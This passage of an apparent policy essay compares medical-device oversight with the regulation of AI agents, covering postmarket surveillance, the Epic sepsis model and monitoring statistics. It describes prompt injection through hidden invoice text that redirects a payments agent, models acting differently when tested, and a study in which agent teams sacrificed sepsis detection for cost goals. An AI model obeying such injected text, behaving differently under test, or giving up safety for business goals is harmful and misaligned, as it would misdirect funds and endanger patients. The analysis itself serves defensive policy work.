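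The EU regulation requires makers to gather data on a device actively and systematically for as long as it is in use, under a written plan. They must summarise what they find every year for Class IIb and III devices, and at least every two years for Class IIa. They must also report a significant rise in minor incidents. Great Britain's 2025 rules impose much the same duties.

In the US, the maker of a device cleared through the FDA's 510(k) process must investigate complaints, but usually doesn't have to check how the software performs at hospitals that haven't complained. Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* notes that the FDA has suggested makers include a performance monitoring plan in their quality system.

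The European approach looks better in principle, but outsiders can hardly test how well it works. The EU has had no public counterpart to MAUDE, and the parts of its new device database that became compulsory in May 2026 didn't include incident reports. Nearly all the evidence on how surveillance works for AI therefore comes from the United States.

### How many reports AI devices produce

Three studies from 2025 used the FDA's records for AI devices. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues) covered adverse-event reports. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and colleagues) covered recalls. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin and colleagues) covered both. In February 2026, Reuters published an investigation based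 on the same FDA database.

| Source | AI devices covered | Adverse-event reports | Recalls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Babic and colleagues | About 950, authorised 2010–2023 | 943 | Not counted |
| Lin and colleagues | 691, cleared up to 2023 | 489, on 36 devices | 113, on 40 devices |
| Lee and colleagues | 950, authorised up to November 2024 | Not counted | 182, on 60 devices |
| Reuters | 1,357 on the FDA's list | At least 1,401, from 2021 to October 2025 | Not counted |

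The counts differ because the researchers used different lists and periods, and because matching a report to a product takes some guesswork. All the counts are very small compared with the two million reports filed each year. Lin and colleagues found no reports for about 95% of the devices. Of the 489 reports they found, 458 were of malfunctions, 30 of injuries and one of a death. Babic and colleagues found that a few products accounted for nearly all the reports in their set.

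This could mean that AI devices are very safe, or that their failures don't get reported. The content of the reports suggests that underreporting is at least part of the explanation. Handley and colleagues read 429 reports on AI devices for a 2024 paper, *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*. They judged that 25% might involve the AI, and that another 35% didn't contain enough information to tell. Only 115 of the reports Reuters found mentioned software, algorithms or programming.

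Recalls are somewhat more informative, because the maker has to state what was wrong. Lee and colleagues found that 109 of 182 recalls were for diagnostic or measurement errors, the most common reason. About 43% of recalls came within a year of authorisation. Devices without reported clinical validation had more recalls, which fits the worry that premarket requirements are too weak. But most recalls also came from publicly traded companies, which may simply have more devices in use and more staff looking for faults.

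Reuters focused mostly on TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. In the roughly three years before the maker added AI in 2021, the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Afterwards it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, and at least 10 people were injured by late 2025. TruDi's current owner said there was no credible evidence that the AI had caused any injury.

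The twelvefold rise in reports is alarming, but it could reflect worse software, wider use, or both, because the database doesn't show how many operations used TruDi before and after 2021. Reuters also found at least 16 reports that Medtronic's implanted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms, though Medtronic said that its device had missed only one. Outsiders can't check either figure without the recordings.

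### Why a wrong answer rarely becomes a report

Suppose a program marks a healthy lung scan as suspicious, and the radiologist disagrees and dismisses the warning. Nobody is hurt, so the hospital has no duty to report the error. The maker might have to report a dangerous malfunction, but it doesn't know about the error. The radiologist would have to stop work to fill in a form about a mistake that took a few seconds to dismiss. Yet these errors could be the best early warning of harm, since another radiologist might trust the program.

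A missed diagnosis is worse for the patient and even less likely to lead to an incident report. If the program and the radiologist both overlook a small tumour, the patient goes home, and another hospital may find the cancer 18 months later. The doctors there are treating the patient, not investigating an old scan, and they may not know that AI was used to read it. The disease seems to have caused the harm, and the radiologist's name is on the scan report.

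It is also hard to say when such an error is a malfunction. US rules define a malfunction as a failure to meet performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended. In its trial, LumineticsCore detected diabetic eye disease in 87.2% of the patients who had it. At that rate, it would miss about 128 of every 1,000 patients with the disease while working as the FDA expected, so a single missed patient doesn't show that anything has gone wrong. A rise to 250 missed patients would, but only someone who could see the results for all 1,000 would notice it.

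Reports of individual failures suit a product that usually works and occasionally breaks in an obvious way. They are less suited to diagnostic software, which is expected to be wrong at some rate, because regulators need to know whether that rate has changed.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic sells electronic record systems to many of the largest US hospitals, and its systems included a model that scored patients' risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals used the score, although the FDA had never reviewed it. Epic had told customers that the model's accuracy was between 0.76 and 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

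*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., University of Michigan, June 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019, about 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's area under the ROC curve was 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. At the threshold tested, it missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all stays, and only 12% of those alerts were correct.

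Epic objected that the researchers had left out the tuning that hospitals are supposed to do before they switch the model on. This was a fair point about the alert threshold, but changing the threshold only trades missed patients for false alarms, or the reverse, and leaves the area under the curve at 0.63.

The researchers could make this finding without an adverse-event report because their hospital had stored the score and outcome for every patient, including those for whom the model had raised no alert. Most makers of medical software can't do this kind of analysis because hospitals hold the outcome data. The study was also slow, coming out 20 months after its last patient left hospital.

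In 2022 Epic released a new version of its sepsis model and began recommending that each hospital train it on its own patients' data before using it. In a randomised trial by Tarabichi and colleagues in a Cleveland emergency department, patients got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours when staff could see the original model's warnings, compared with 3.0 hours when they could not. The warnings also went to pharmacists, who could act on them.

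But another Michigan study, published by Kamran and colleagues in 2024, suggested that the original model had partly been detecting what doctors already suspected, and a warning isn't worth much once a doctor has started to act. When the researchers used scores from the whole hospital stay, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time. The figure was 62% when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% when they used only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, one of the first things doctors do when they suspect sepsis.

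The FDA's 2022 and 2026 guidance treated this kind of software as regulated. In April 2024, the agency authorised Prenosis's AI product for diagnosing sepsis. Epic continued to offer its own model to hospitals.

### Less certainty before release for more monitoring after it

In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA raises the possibility of accepting "greater premarket uncertainty" about the benefits and risks of a generative AI device if the maker monitors it more closely after release. Crowell & Moring describes three tools for this, which work quite differently.

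The first way to monitor an agent is to repeat the pre-sale benchmarks at regular intervals and compare the results with thresholds set in advance. Like re-testing after a planned change, this would reveal that a supplier had changed the foundation model, but it wouldn't reveal that the users had changed, because the test questions stay the same. If fraudsters invented a new kind of fake invoice, for example, the payments agent could miss it and still score as well as before on last year's fakes.

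The second tool is to have clinicians, who would be independent according to Hall Render, review a sample of real inputs and outputs. This shows how the device performs on the cases it gets in use. But it depends on reviewers noticing errors, and a small sample will contain few or none.

The third is drift detection, which looks for changes in the input data, the users or the device's components. It doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so a computer can do it continuously. For example, Wong and colleagues counted the Epic model's alerts at 24 hospitals in the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic. The number of patients fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%, even though nobody had changed the model. Anyone monitoring the count would have seen that something was wrong, but not whether the extra alerts were false or the patients were sicker.

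According to Hall Render, the FDA asks whether other AI systems could do some of this monitoring and accepts that someone would have to evaluate those systems too.

#### The case for the exchange

The consultancy Innolitics calls monitoring after release the most important idea in the discussion paper. It argues that a study before release measures one version of a product on one group of patients, months before launch, and can bankrupt a small company that has no revenue yet. Monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics therefore wants to shift the burden of evidence from before the sale to after it. It has an obvious commercial interest, but its description of premarket studies is accurate. For example, no study in 2018 could have found the failure of the Epic model's alerts in spring 2020.

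FDA's *Consideration of Uncertainty in Making Benefit-Risk Determinations in Medical Device Premarket Approvals* explains how the agency weighs uncertainty when it decides on premarket approvals, De Novo requests and some devices for rare conditions. The consumer group CSPI commented on the draft that it was reasonable for the acceptable level of uncertainty to depend on public need, the probable benefits and how feasible it is to collect data after sale. However, the guidance doesn't cover 510(k), the route that nearly all AI devices take.

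The FDA is already trying a stronger form of the exchange in a pilot called TEMPO. Companies in the pilot collect data from real use while exempt from premarket authorisation, MedTech Dive reports. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

#### The case against it

Lenz writes that the FDA has been reluctant to make this exchange in practice, even where its guidance allows it. She also thinks the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers. Covington points out that the agency hasn't said how much monitoring each level of risk would require, so nobody can yet judge what the public would get in return.

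Release also changes the maker's incentives. Until then, the company needs evidence to start earning money from the product, but afterwards it is already earning, and new evidence can only cost it money. The mesh studies show where that can lead. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer at Haynes Boone, told MedTech Dive that she expects the FDA to rely heavily on companies to provide updates. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told the same outlet that she welcomed the FDA's attention to monitoring, but that standards are still looser than they should be. In her experience, she said, vendors don't always make sure their products keep working well.

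The strongest objection is that, under the exchange, patients bear the risk while the evidence is collected. How serious this is depends on how much harm each error does and how long it takes to notice the problem. Suppose a fault raises the payments agent's errors from 10 a month to 30, and monitoring takes two months to reveal it. By then, the fault has caused 40 extra wrong payments. If payments are limited to $500 each, the company has lost at most $20,000 and may recover much of it, but with a limit of $50,000 it could have lost $2 million.

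Relaxing premarket tests in exchange for closer monitoring therefore makes sense for systems whose errors are minor, visible and reversible. For software that starts clot-dissolving treatment, even excellent monitoring would mostly record deaths after they happened. A regulator would also have to set up the monitoring before it relaxed the tests. Evidence from MAUDE suggests that the FDA would be replacing a premarket review that has some weaknesses with a surveillance system that barely detects AI errors.

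### Who should do the monitoring

In autumn 2025 the FDA asked for advice on measuring how AI devices perform in real use. It received more than 100 comments, and MedTech Dive found that they split largely by who would have to do the work.

RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports that device makers wanted no new duties and considered the existing quality rules sufficient. The trade group AdvaMed warned that duplicate requirements could harm both safety and innovation. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association suggested that locked models might not need monitoring after release at all, since they don't change by themselves. The Epic model is a counterexample, because the patients changed while the model stayed the same.

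Hospitals agreed that AI devices need monitoring but wanted the makers to do it. The American Hospital Association, which represents nearly 5,000 hospitals and other organisations, took this position in a letter (AHA, 2025). It also asked the FDA to update its reporting forms to cover problems specific to AI, such as a mismatch between the training data and a hospital's own patients, according to 24x7. It pointed out that small and rural hospitals may lack the staff for monitoring. It wanted the effort to go to high-risk devices, and it suggested that makers with a detailed monitoring plan could get through clearance more easily. The makers' customers had thus proposed a version of the exchange nine months before the FDA's paper. The American College of Surgeons also wanted vendors, not surgeons, to be responsible.

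Patients asked for different measurements. Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patients' rights group, told the FDA that a misfiring device often means extra visits, extra tests and confusion about why a treatment plan has changed. None of these is a serious injury, so none would appear in MAUDE. Other comments asked that patients be told when AI had influenced their care and when its maker had updated it.

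The FDA's 2026 discussion paper makes manufacturers responsible for monitoring, with possible roles for clinicians, hospitals and insurers, according to MedTech Dive. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) describes lobbying by provider groups, who argue that manufacturers should answer for safety and performance because manufacturers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools.

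The maker often can't monitor the software alone, although the providers are right about expertise. Calculating an error rate requires the maker's records of the software's version and output as well as the hospital's records of what happened to the patient. Similarly, the payments agent's developer can see that it paid $5,200, but only the company learns three weeks later that the supplier never received the money. A rule that makes the developer responsible for monitoring won't help unless the customer also has to share outcomes with the developer.

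### Driverless cars and the missing denominator

Driverless cars are easier to monitor than medical software because their mileage is recorded. Since 2021, the US road safety agency has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. A crash is hard to overlook, and another driver, a police officer or an insurer usually knows about it too. The reports don't include the total distance driven, and the agency warns against comparing companies on crash numbers alone. But some operators publish their mileage, and California requires mileage reports.

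With both the number of crashes and the miles driven, researchers can calculate a crash rate. In 2025, Kusano and colleagues published a comparison covering 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver. The cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. Waymo did the study itself, and the result depends on how it estimated the human rate, because people don't report every crash. Outsiders have the crash reports and the mileage, so they can redo the calculation with other assumptions, which nobody can do for TruDi.

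A fleet's mileage also shows how much is still unknown about its safety. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than human drivers. The calculation is the same as for the payments agent's 3,000 clean trials, but applied to a much rarer event.

An AI agent's error rate has no obvious unit like the mile, so a developer could choose one that makes the rate look low. An agent that makes 10 wrong payments out of 10,000 has an error rate of 0.1%, but the rate falls to 0.02% if the developer counts each of the five steps per invoice as an action. Steps that can't lose money, such as reading a delivery record, shouldn't be counted. The regulator should choose the unit, and the number of payments sent would be sensible here, along with their total value.

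Medical agencies could also compare the number of problem reports with how much the software is used. Software that runs on a hospital's network can count the scans it processes, and a maker that charges per scan already counts them. If the FDA required an annual count for each version, it could at least tell whether reports were rising faster than use.

### What a regulator of agents would need

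Action logs come first, because without them an investigator can't find out what an agent did. For each payment, the log should record the version of the model and its instructions, the documents the agent read, each tool it used and what the tool returned, and who approved the payment, if anyone. The agent must not be able to edit the log. A foundation model supplier may hold part of this record, and Hall Render lists the availability of audit logs among the things the FDA's proposed master file could cover.

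The regulator would then have to define an incident by what the agent did, not only by the harm that followed. Otherwise, an agent that sends $40,000 to a stranger's account would have no incident on its record if the bank happened to stop the transfer. The following would work for payments, though the deadlines are a matter of judgement:

| Event | Treatment | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent pays the wrong account | Incident report | 5 working days, or 2 days if other customers could have the same fault |
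| The agent exceeds its permissions, even if nobody loses money | Incident report | 15 days |
| A clerk, bank or supplier stops a wrong payment | Near-miss report | Monthly, with details of any new kind of error |
| The agent holds a payment that was correct | Count only | Monthly |

Near misses are useful to study because they are more common than serious losses and often have the same causes. A company may have one serious loss in five years but 20 near misses a month. But people won't report them if it gets them into trouble. Since the 1970s, pilots and others in US aviation have been able to send confidential reports to NASA, which can't punish anyone. The aviation regulator generally waives its penalties for people who report an unintentional violation within 10 days. Reporting is easier with software, because the approval screen can record each rejected payment automatically and the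 clerk only has to choose a reason.

Every customer should also report how many payments its agent made, including in months when nothing went wrong. The MAUDE counts are of little use mainly because there is no matching record of how often the devices were used.

Regulators need the power to suspend an agent before they have proved what went wrong. In October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise struck a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had just hit, and dragged her about 20 feet. California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later, partly because it believed the company had misrepresented safety information. If the department had waited for a full investigation, the cars would have stayed on the road for months.

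Suspending an agent is technically simple because the bank can withdraw one permission. But if hundreds of companies rely on the same agent, a sudden stop could leave thousands of suppliers unpaid. The regulator should therefore be able to order a milder measure, such as a lower spending limit or a return to the version that only drafts payments. Companies would need to keep enough trained clerks to make that possible.

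### Whether a monthly sample can find a problem

Suppose 0.1% of the agent's payments are wrong, and a change in suppliers' invoices raises this to 0.3%. At 10,000 payments a month, the number of wrong payments goes from 10 to 30. The company has an accountant check a random 200 payments each month. The chance of finding at least one error is:

- before the rise, 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%
- after the rise, 1 − 0.997²⁰⁰ ≈ 45%

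A monthly sample of 200 is too small to show reliably whether the error rate has risen. In more than half of the months after the rise, the accountant finds no errors and the company concludes that nothing is wrong. If the company investigates whenever the accountant finds an error, it will also have about two false alarms a year while the agent is working normally.

In a monthly sample of 2,000 payments, the accountant can expect to find two errors before the rise and six after it. If the company investigates whenever the accountant finds five or more, it has about a 5% chance of a false alarm each month and about a 71% chance of noticing the rise. Combining two months of samples and investigating at eight or more errors raises the chance of noticing to 91%, with about the same risk of a false alarm. But at three minutes per payment, checking 2,000 payments takes 100 hours a month.

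The company could save most of that time by having a second AI system check every payment and send the doubtful ones to the accountant. Suppose it flags 80% of the wrong payments and 1% of the correct ones. The accountant then gets about 108 payments in a normal month, eight of them wrong, and about 124 after the rise, 24 of them wrong. The increase from eight to 24 is easy to notice, and checking the flagged payments takes about six hours. But the 80% rate may not hold for the new errors. If the second system has the same weakness as the agent, it will miss them too, so the company should still check some unflagged payments at random and plant a few errors to see whether the system finds them.

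Pooling results would help companies that can't afford any of this. If 100 companies use the same agent and each checks 200 payments a month, together they check 20,000. They can expect to find 20 errors a month before the rise and 60 after it, so the developer or the regulator would see the rise at once, which no single company could do. This works only if the companies define an error in the same way and report their results even when they find no errors.

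## Where AI agents differ from medical software

Pooling error counts across companies works because every copy of the payments agent does the same job, and an accountant can tell whether each payment was right. Device regulation depends on several similar assumptions, which mostly hold for a program that reads X-rays, but any of them can fail for an AI agent. One critic thinks device law already fails for medical AI, which would make it a poor model for anything else.

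### Whether device law fits AI within medicine

The legal scholar Robert Kim (2026), in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, argues that AI isn't a medical device. Congress wrote the 1976 device amendments for physical objects. The FDA extended them to software in the late 1980s, which Kim likens to calling a way of peeling potatoes a kitchen appliance. The agency later treated AI as another kind of software.

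Kim accepts that software will remain in use, but he thinks AI differs from ordinary software. Programmers design ordinary software function by function, so a reviewer can read the code and work out what it does. A machine-learning model acquires its abilities in training, and a reviewer can learn almost nothing about them from its design. For example, developers have used the same type of neural network to recognise speech and to classify particle collisions. Kim makes an exception for simple linear models, because a reviewer can examine the effect of each part separately. He wants all other models to be tested on real-world data, as a drug is tested when nobody fully understands how it works.

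The FDA assigns risk classes by a product's purpose and hardly at all by its technology, so a program that analyses snoring is in Class II along with one that assesses strokes in their first six hours. The five largest product categories for AI contain nearly half of all AI devices, and none of the five has requirements specific to AI.

Kim's case against the 510(k) route is stronger. A product can qualify because its technology resembles that of its predicate, but two AI models can share a design and training data and still perform differently. In one experiment he cites, researchers repeatedly retrained a language model after randomly resetting only its last layer, and its accuracy varied by tens of percentage points. He also cites a review in which 70 of 86 radiology AI systems did worse on data from outside their development.

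Kim offers three remedies. Congress could keep AI under device law but let a new product rely on a predicate only if it performs at least as well as the predicate on fresh data. Congress could instead regulate AI as a drug, though Kim admits that this would split AI and the software around it between two FDA centres. Or the FDA could open a new centre for medical AI, which he prefers for the long term.

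The FDA looks at more evidence than Kim suggests. He describes 510(k) as having no testing requirements, but for UpDoc, the insulin-dosing app, the FDA reviewed usability studies and the fuller software documentation it expects when errors could seriously affect patients. He objects to change-control plans because nobody can predict how a retrained model will behave. He is right about that, but under a plan the maker has to test the model before releasing it, and the tests don't depend on knowing how it works. His best evidence, which concerns predicates, counts against 510(k) more than against treating AI as a device, because the De Novo and premarket approval routes already let the FDA demand the tests he wants. A regulator of AI agents has no predicates yet and could leave out the 510(k) route.

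Others argue that device law fits AI well if the product does a limited job under a clinician's supervision. Innolitics cites UpDoc as proof, and argues that the FDA regulates functions, not models, so it doesn't have to decide what kind of thing a language model is. According to Digital Health Insights, the Nixon Law Group sees UpDoc's clearance as a possible "regulatory blueprint for clinical AI" that needs no new process. The review took 85 days, according to the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database. In a briefing paper for its advisory committee, the FDA wrote that its approach to generative AI devices is similar in many ways to its approach to AI devices in general.

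This view is right about UpDoc and probably about many similar products. But UpDoc fits the law because fixed code sets the dose and a clinician sets the limits. Steptoe calls the clearance narrow, with a wide gap around it. Medicine also has little experience of agents that act alone. Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 developers, clinicians and researchers for *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* and found that health care agents work under near-total human oversight, whatever their marketing suggests. Device law has therefore worked for agents mainly where developers kept them under close control.

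### Products that people use for anything

A product's intended use determines whether device law covers it, which class it belongs to and what the maker has to test. These rules are hard to apply to a product with no particular use. Suppose a patient asks whether 22 units of insulin tonight would be too much. UpDoc, which the FDA has reviewed, can answer only from the plan the patient's clinician has set. A general chatbot can answer without a plan, a dose limit or any FDA review, because its maker sells it as a general assistant.

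Commercial chatbots don't currently fall under the FDA's purview, MedTech Dive reports. Kellie Owens, an ethicist at New York University, considers them one of the more dangerous applications of generative AI in health. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots and AI companions, however companies market them. At an FDA advisory meeting in 2025, the researcher William Agnew cited a study in which nearly a quarter of people who use language models said they had used one for mental health. He added that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists. The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper leaves this gap in oversight. According to Covington, the agency accepts that some agentic systems aren't devices and proposes no separate framework for those that are.

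Narrow products have a milder form of the problem. Kim describes an AI system that the FDA cleared only to flag scans that may show a stroke, so that doctors look at those first. To do this the model has to recognise signs of stroke, so doctors who find it reliable may start to treat its alerts as a diagnosis, a use nobody has tested. Doctors also use physical devices in unapproved ways, but they can tell from a catheter's width and strength where it can safely go, and they have no similar way to see a model's limits.

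The FDA can already look beyond the maker's own claims, and a chatbot that introduces itself as a therapist is good evidence of its maker's intent. A regulator could also look at how people actually use a product. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, although whether a system is high-risk still depends largely on its intended purpose.

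A chatbot company can measure actual use by having software sort conversations by subject. A rule should use the number of conversations on a subject rather than their share of the total. If a chatbot handles 100 million conversations a week and 0.1% are about insulin doses, that is 100,000 conversations a week, and a rule based on the product's main use would miss all of them. Above some number, the developer would have to test the chatbot on that subject or block it. Blocking has a drawback, because some of those users have no doctor to ask.

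When a system can act, its permissions are a better guide to what it is used for than its conversations are. A general office assistant becomes a payments agent when a customer connects it to the bank, and that connection leaves a record. A regulator can then apply the line test and the grading scale to payments, however the product is marketed. But this fails if the customer gives the agent control of a web browser that is already logged in to the bank, because that one permission covers everything the customer can do online. To prevent this, the bank would have to require a separate permission for agents. Most of the method would then work for agents that act, though much less of it works for a chatbot that only talks.

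### Harm from a series of acceptable steps

Diagnostic software is fairly easy to test because each output can be checked against a correct answer. LumineticsCore, for example, either finds the eye disease it screens for or misses it. Agents are harder to test because they can take a series of steps that are each acceptable and still cause harm.

Suppose the company's suppliers offer a 2% discount for early payment. In one week the agent pays 60 invoices of $400 each ahead of time and saves $480. An accountant who checked all 60 payments would find no errors, because each is for the right amount, goes to the right account and stays within the limits. But together they take nearly $24,000 out of the bank two days before wages are due, and the company can't pay its staff.

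According to *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, current benchmarks mostly score isolated predictions on fixed data, so they don't show how one decision affects the next. An agent may also have to revise its first assessment when a laboratory result arrives hours later, without contradicting its earlier recommendations. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues cite an analysis in which 83% of agent evaluations measured technical correctness, 53% looked at safety and governance, and only 5% looked at behaviour over time. They also describe a benchmark that gives a score of zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks the user's credit card details.

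Medical trials can address part of this problem by measuring the combined effect of many decisions. In the trial of Control-IQ, the automatic insulin system, researchers measured how much of the time patients' glucose stayed within range over six months, so they didn't have to judge whether each of thousands of adjustments was correct. A regulator could likewise check at the end of the month whether the payments agent_had paid suppliers the right amounts on time and always kept enough cash for wages.

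Glucose is a single number, however, and doctors broadly agree on the healthy range. An agent that runs all of a company's purchasing affects its cash, stock and relations with suppliers, and can improve one at the expense of another. The company would need a list of outcomes the agent must avoid, and it can list only those somebody has thought of. Testing whole tasks therefore works well for agents too, but a pass mark based on correct answers works only for narrow steps, such as reading the amount on an invoice.

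### Users without training

The decision-support exemption relies on trained clinicians to catch mistakes, and a licensing board can discipline clinicians who approve treatment carelessly. But anyone can use an AI agent. At a company with ten employees, the owner may approve an agent's payments with no training in bookkeeping, and there may be nobody else who understands the accounts any better.

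Device regulators have long experience with untrained users. A public defibrillator analyses the heart rhythm and allows a shock only if it detects a rhythm that a shock can treat, so a bystander can use it safely without knowing how to read a heart trace. UpDoc's maker tested its app on patients with different levels of experience with technology and with managing diabetes, and had to show that they could do every critical task safely. An agent developer could run the same kind of test with business owners.

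UpDoc also divides the work between a trained person and an untrained one. It is available only on prescription, and the patient's phone app works within settings that the clinician chooses in a separate web portal. Likewise, an accountant could set the payment agent's limits and approved suppliers, and the owner could then use the agent but not change either. This division is probably the most useful idea device law offers for consumer agents, because it doesn't require the user to be an expert.

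The exemption isn't a good model for AI agents because it relies on users to catch mistakes, and the experiments with wrong advice suggest that this was optimistic even for doctors.

### Harm to people who never chose the product

When the FDA weighs a device's benefits against its risks, the patient who could benefit is usually the one who could be harmed. The company that uses a payments agent gets the benefit, but the agent's mistakes may harm suppliers who never agreed to deal with it.

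Suppose the agent wrongly holds 2% of invoices for ten days because their layout is unusual. The company keeps its money longer, so it has no reason to complain. If 1,000 companies of the same size use the agent, it delays 200,000 payments a month. No single delay would count as a serious incident, and most of the harm would fall on small suppliers with home-made invoices.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar conflict in an experiment where AI agents built a program to choose 50 of 90 news articles to recommend. Half the articles were misinformation, which tended to attract more views. If the program had chosen the 50 articles with the most views, 72% of its recommendations would have been misinformation. A publisher that measured only views would have considered this a success.

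Device agencies sometimes consider harm to people other than the patient. A false negative on a tuberculosis test can endanger the patient's family, and an X-ray machine has to be safe for the staff who operate it. But these are exceptions that regulators can foresee from the type of device. With agents, harm to outsiders is common enough that regulators should check every agent for it.

The grading scale can account for this if the regulator counts consequences for everyone affected and multiplies a small harm by the number of people who suffer it. Surveillance needs more changes. Suppliers would need to know that an agent had held their payment, and they would need a way to complain to someone other than the customer who is paying them late. The developer should also compare delays across types of supplier, since an average could hide the problem.

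Device regulation has no tool for some harms that agents could cause together even when each one does its job. For example, if agents at most companies came to choose the same large supplier because its invoices are easy to process, smaller suppliers might go out of business.

### Attackers

Most medical device failures are accidental. A worn part or a coding error causes failures at some rate, and enough trials will give a rough estimate of that rate. An attacker, however, looks for the rare input that makes an AI agent fail and then uses it again.

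An invoice might contain an instruction, in white text on a white background, to pay a different account. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It works on AI agents because a language model receives its instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text, with no firm boundary between them. If the trick succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a fraudster who sends five altered invoices to each of 1,000 companies has a 99% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰), at almost no cost. An error rate that would be acceptable for honest invoices is therefore much too high when fraudsters can send altered ones in bulk.

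A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, so good test results may overstate how well it behaves in use.

Some patients lie to obtain opioids, a problem that Utah's prescribing pilots avoid by excluding controlled drugs. Device law also addresses ordinary hacking. Since 2023, it has required makers of internet-connected devices to give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing security flaws. Such a plan is less suited to prompt injection than to flaws a programmer can repair, because an agent that processes invoices has to read text from strangers, and developers can't yet guarantee that the model will ignore instructions in it.

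In late 2024, Innolitics advised device makers to restrict a product's inputs and outputs so that users can't use it as a general-purpose chatbot like ChatGPT. The FDA's proposed benchmarks would at least test how well a device resists manipulation.

A regulator can keep such tests, but should treat them as a search for weaknesses rather than a measure of the failure rate. Testers should therefore be free to invent new attacks, and should keep doing so after release. Limits in the banking software carry over best to AI agents, because they can block a payment to an unapproved account even if the model follows a hidden instruction.

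### Agents that work with other agents

The FDA normally reviews a device as a separate product, but companies increasingly use AI agents in teams, where one agent divides up a task and others do the parts. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams with single agents on 12 tasks. The teams achieved business goals better but showed less regard for safety and ethics.

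In November 2026, Srinivasan and colleagues published a study of the reasons, using five of Anthropic's models. Each team had one agent as project manager and eight that wrote code, all running on the same model. Besides the news recommender, the teams had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

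The test was designed so that no program could both catch 95% of sepsis cases and stay within the cost limit. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 patients. At $4,000 for each treated patient and $500 for each untreated one, the average cost would be at least $1,445. The agents were given both goals and had to decide which one to miss.

Teams gave up far more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs built by teams than for those built by single agents. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models and 5 or less for the other two. On the news task, however, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others. A regulator therefore couldn't predict a team's behaviour from tests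 of a single agent, or even from the same team's results on a different task.

Much of the single agent's advantage over the team came from diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. In the sepsis task, agents in a team kept to their own parts of the program. Teams less often ran the finished program on real data, so they less often discovered that it was missing patients. When they did, they were less likely to try to fix it. After the researchers allowed for these three behaviours, the single agent's advantage fell from 24 percentage points to 4. This explanation fitted the news task less well. It also relies on an AI model's reading of the transcripts, and that reading may contain mistakes.

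Teams of agents often built less safe programs than a single agent did, even when the agents reviewed each other's work or talked in a group chat. The most reliable remedy was for the project manager to write down the safety requirements at the start and make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with the authority to change anyone's code. A similar arrangement also worked best when teams of agents wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. The study covered only Anthropic's models. All the agents in a team were also meant to cooperate, so the remedy may not work for agents with competing interests.

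Suppose the company replaces its payments agent with two agents, one that maintains supplier records and one that makes payments. The second detects that an account number has changed, but it isn't responsible for supplier records, so it pays. Telling both agents to be careful may not help much. The company should give one agent, or preferably a person, responsibility for the whole process and the power to stop any payment.

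Errors can also spread through a team of agents without any lapse of responsibility. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues cite a study in which medical agents seldom invented facts when they worked alone. They did so at rates approaching 14% when they were combined in a pipeline, because an early error forced later agents to fill in gaps.

Device regulators have some experience with products that work together. In a closed-loop insulin system, the sensor, the dosing program and the pump may come from different companies, and the FDA sets requirements for communication between them. These requirements work because the components exchange a few kinds of data in a fixed format, whereas agents exchange ordinary language and can request almost anything from each other.

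A regulator can still require tests of the complete team if one company assembles it. Replacing any member should then count as a change to the whole team under the change-control plan. Agents from separate companies are harder to test together. Suppose a supplier's billing agent resends each overdue invoice under a new number, and the customer's payments agent pays it as a new bill. Each agent might pass its own tests. With 50 billing agents and 50 payments agents on the market, there would be 2,500 pairs to test, and every update to one agent would affect 50 of them. Fixed message formats and a ban on changing invoice numbers would help more than testing every pair.

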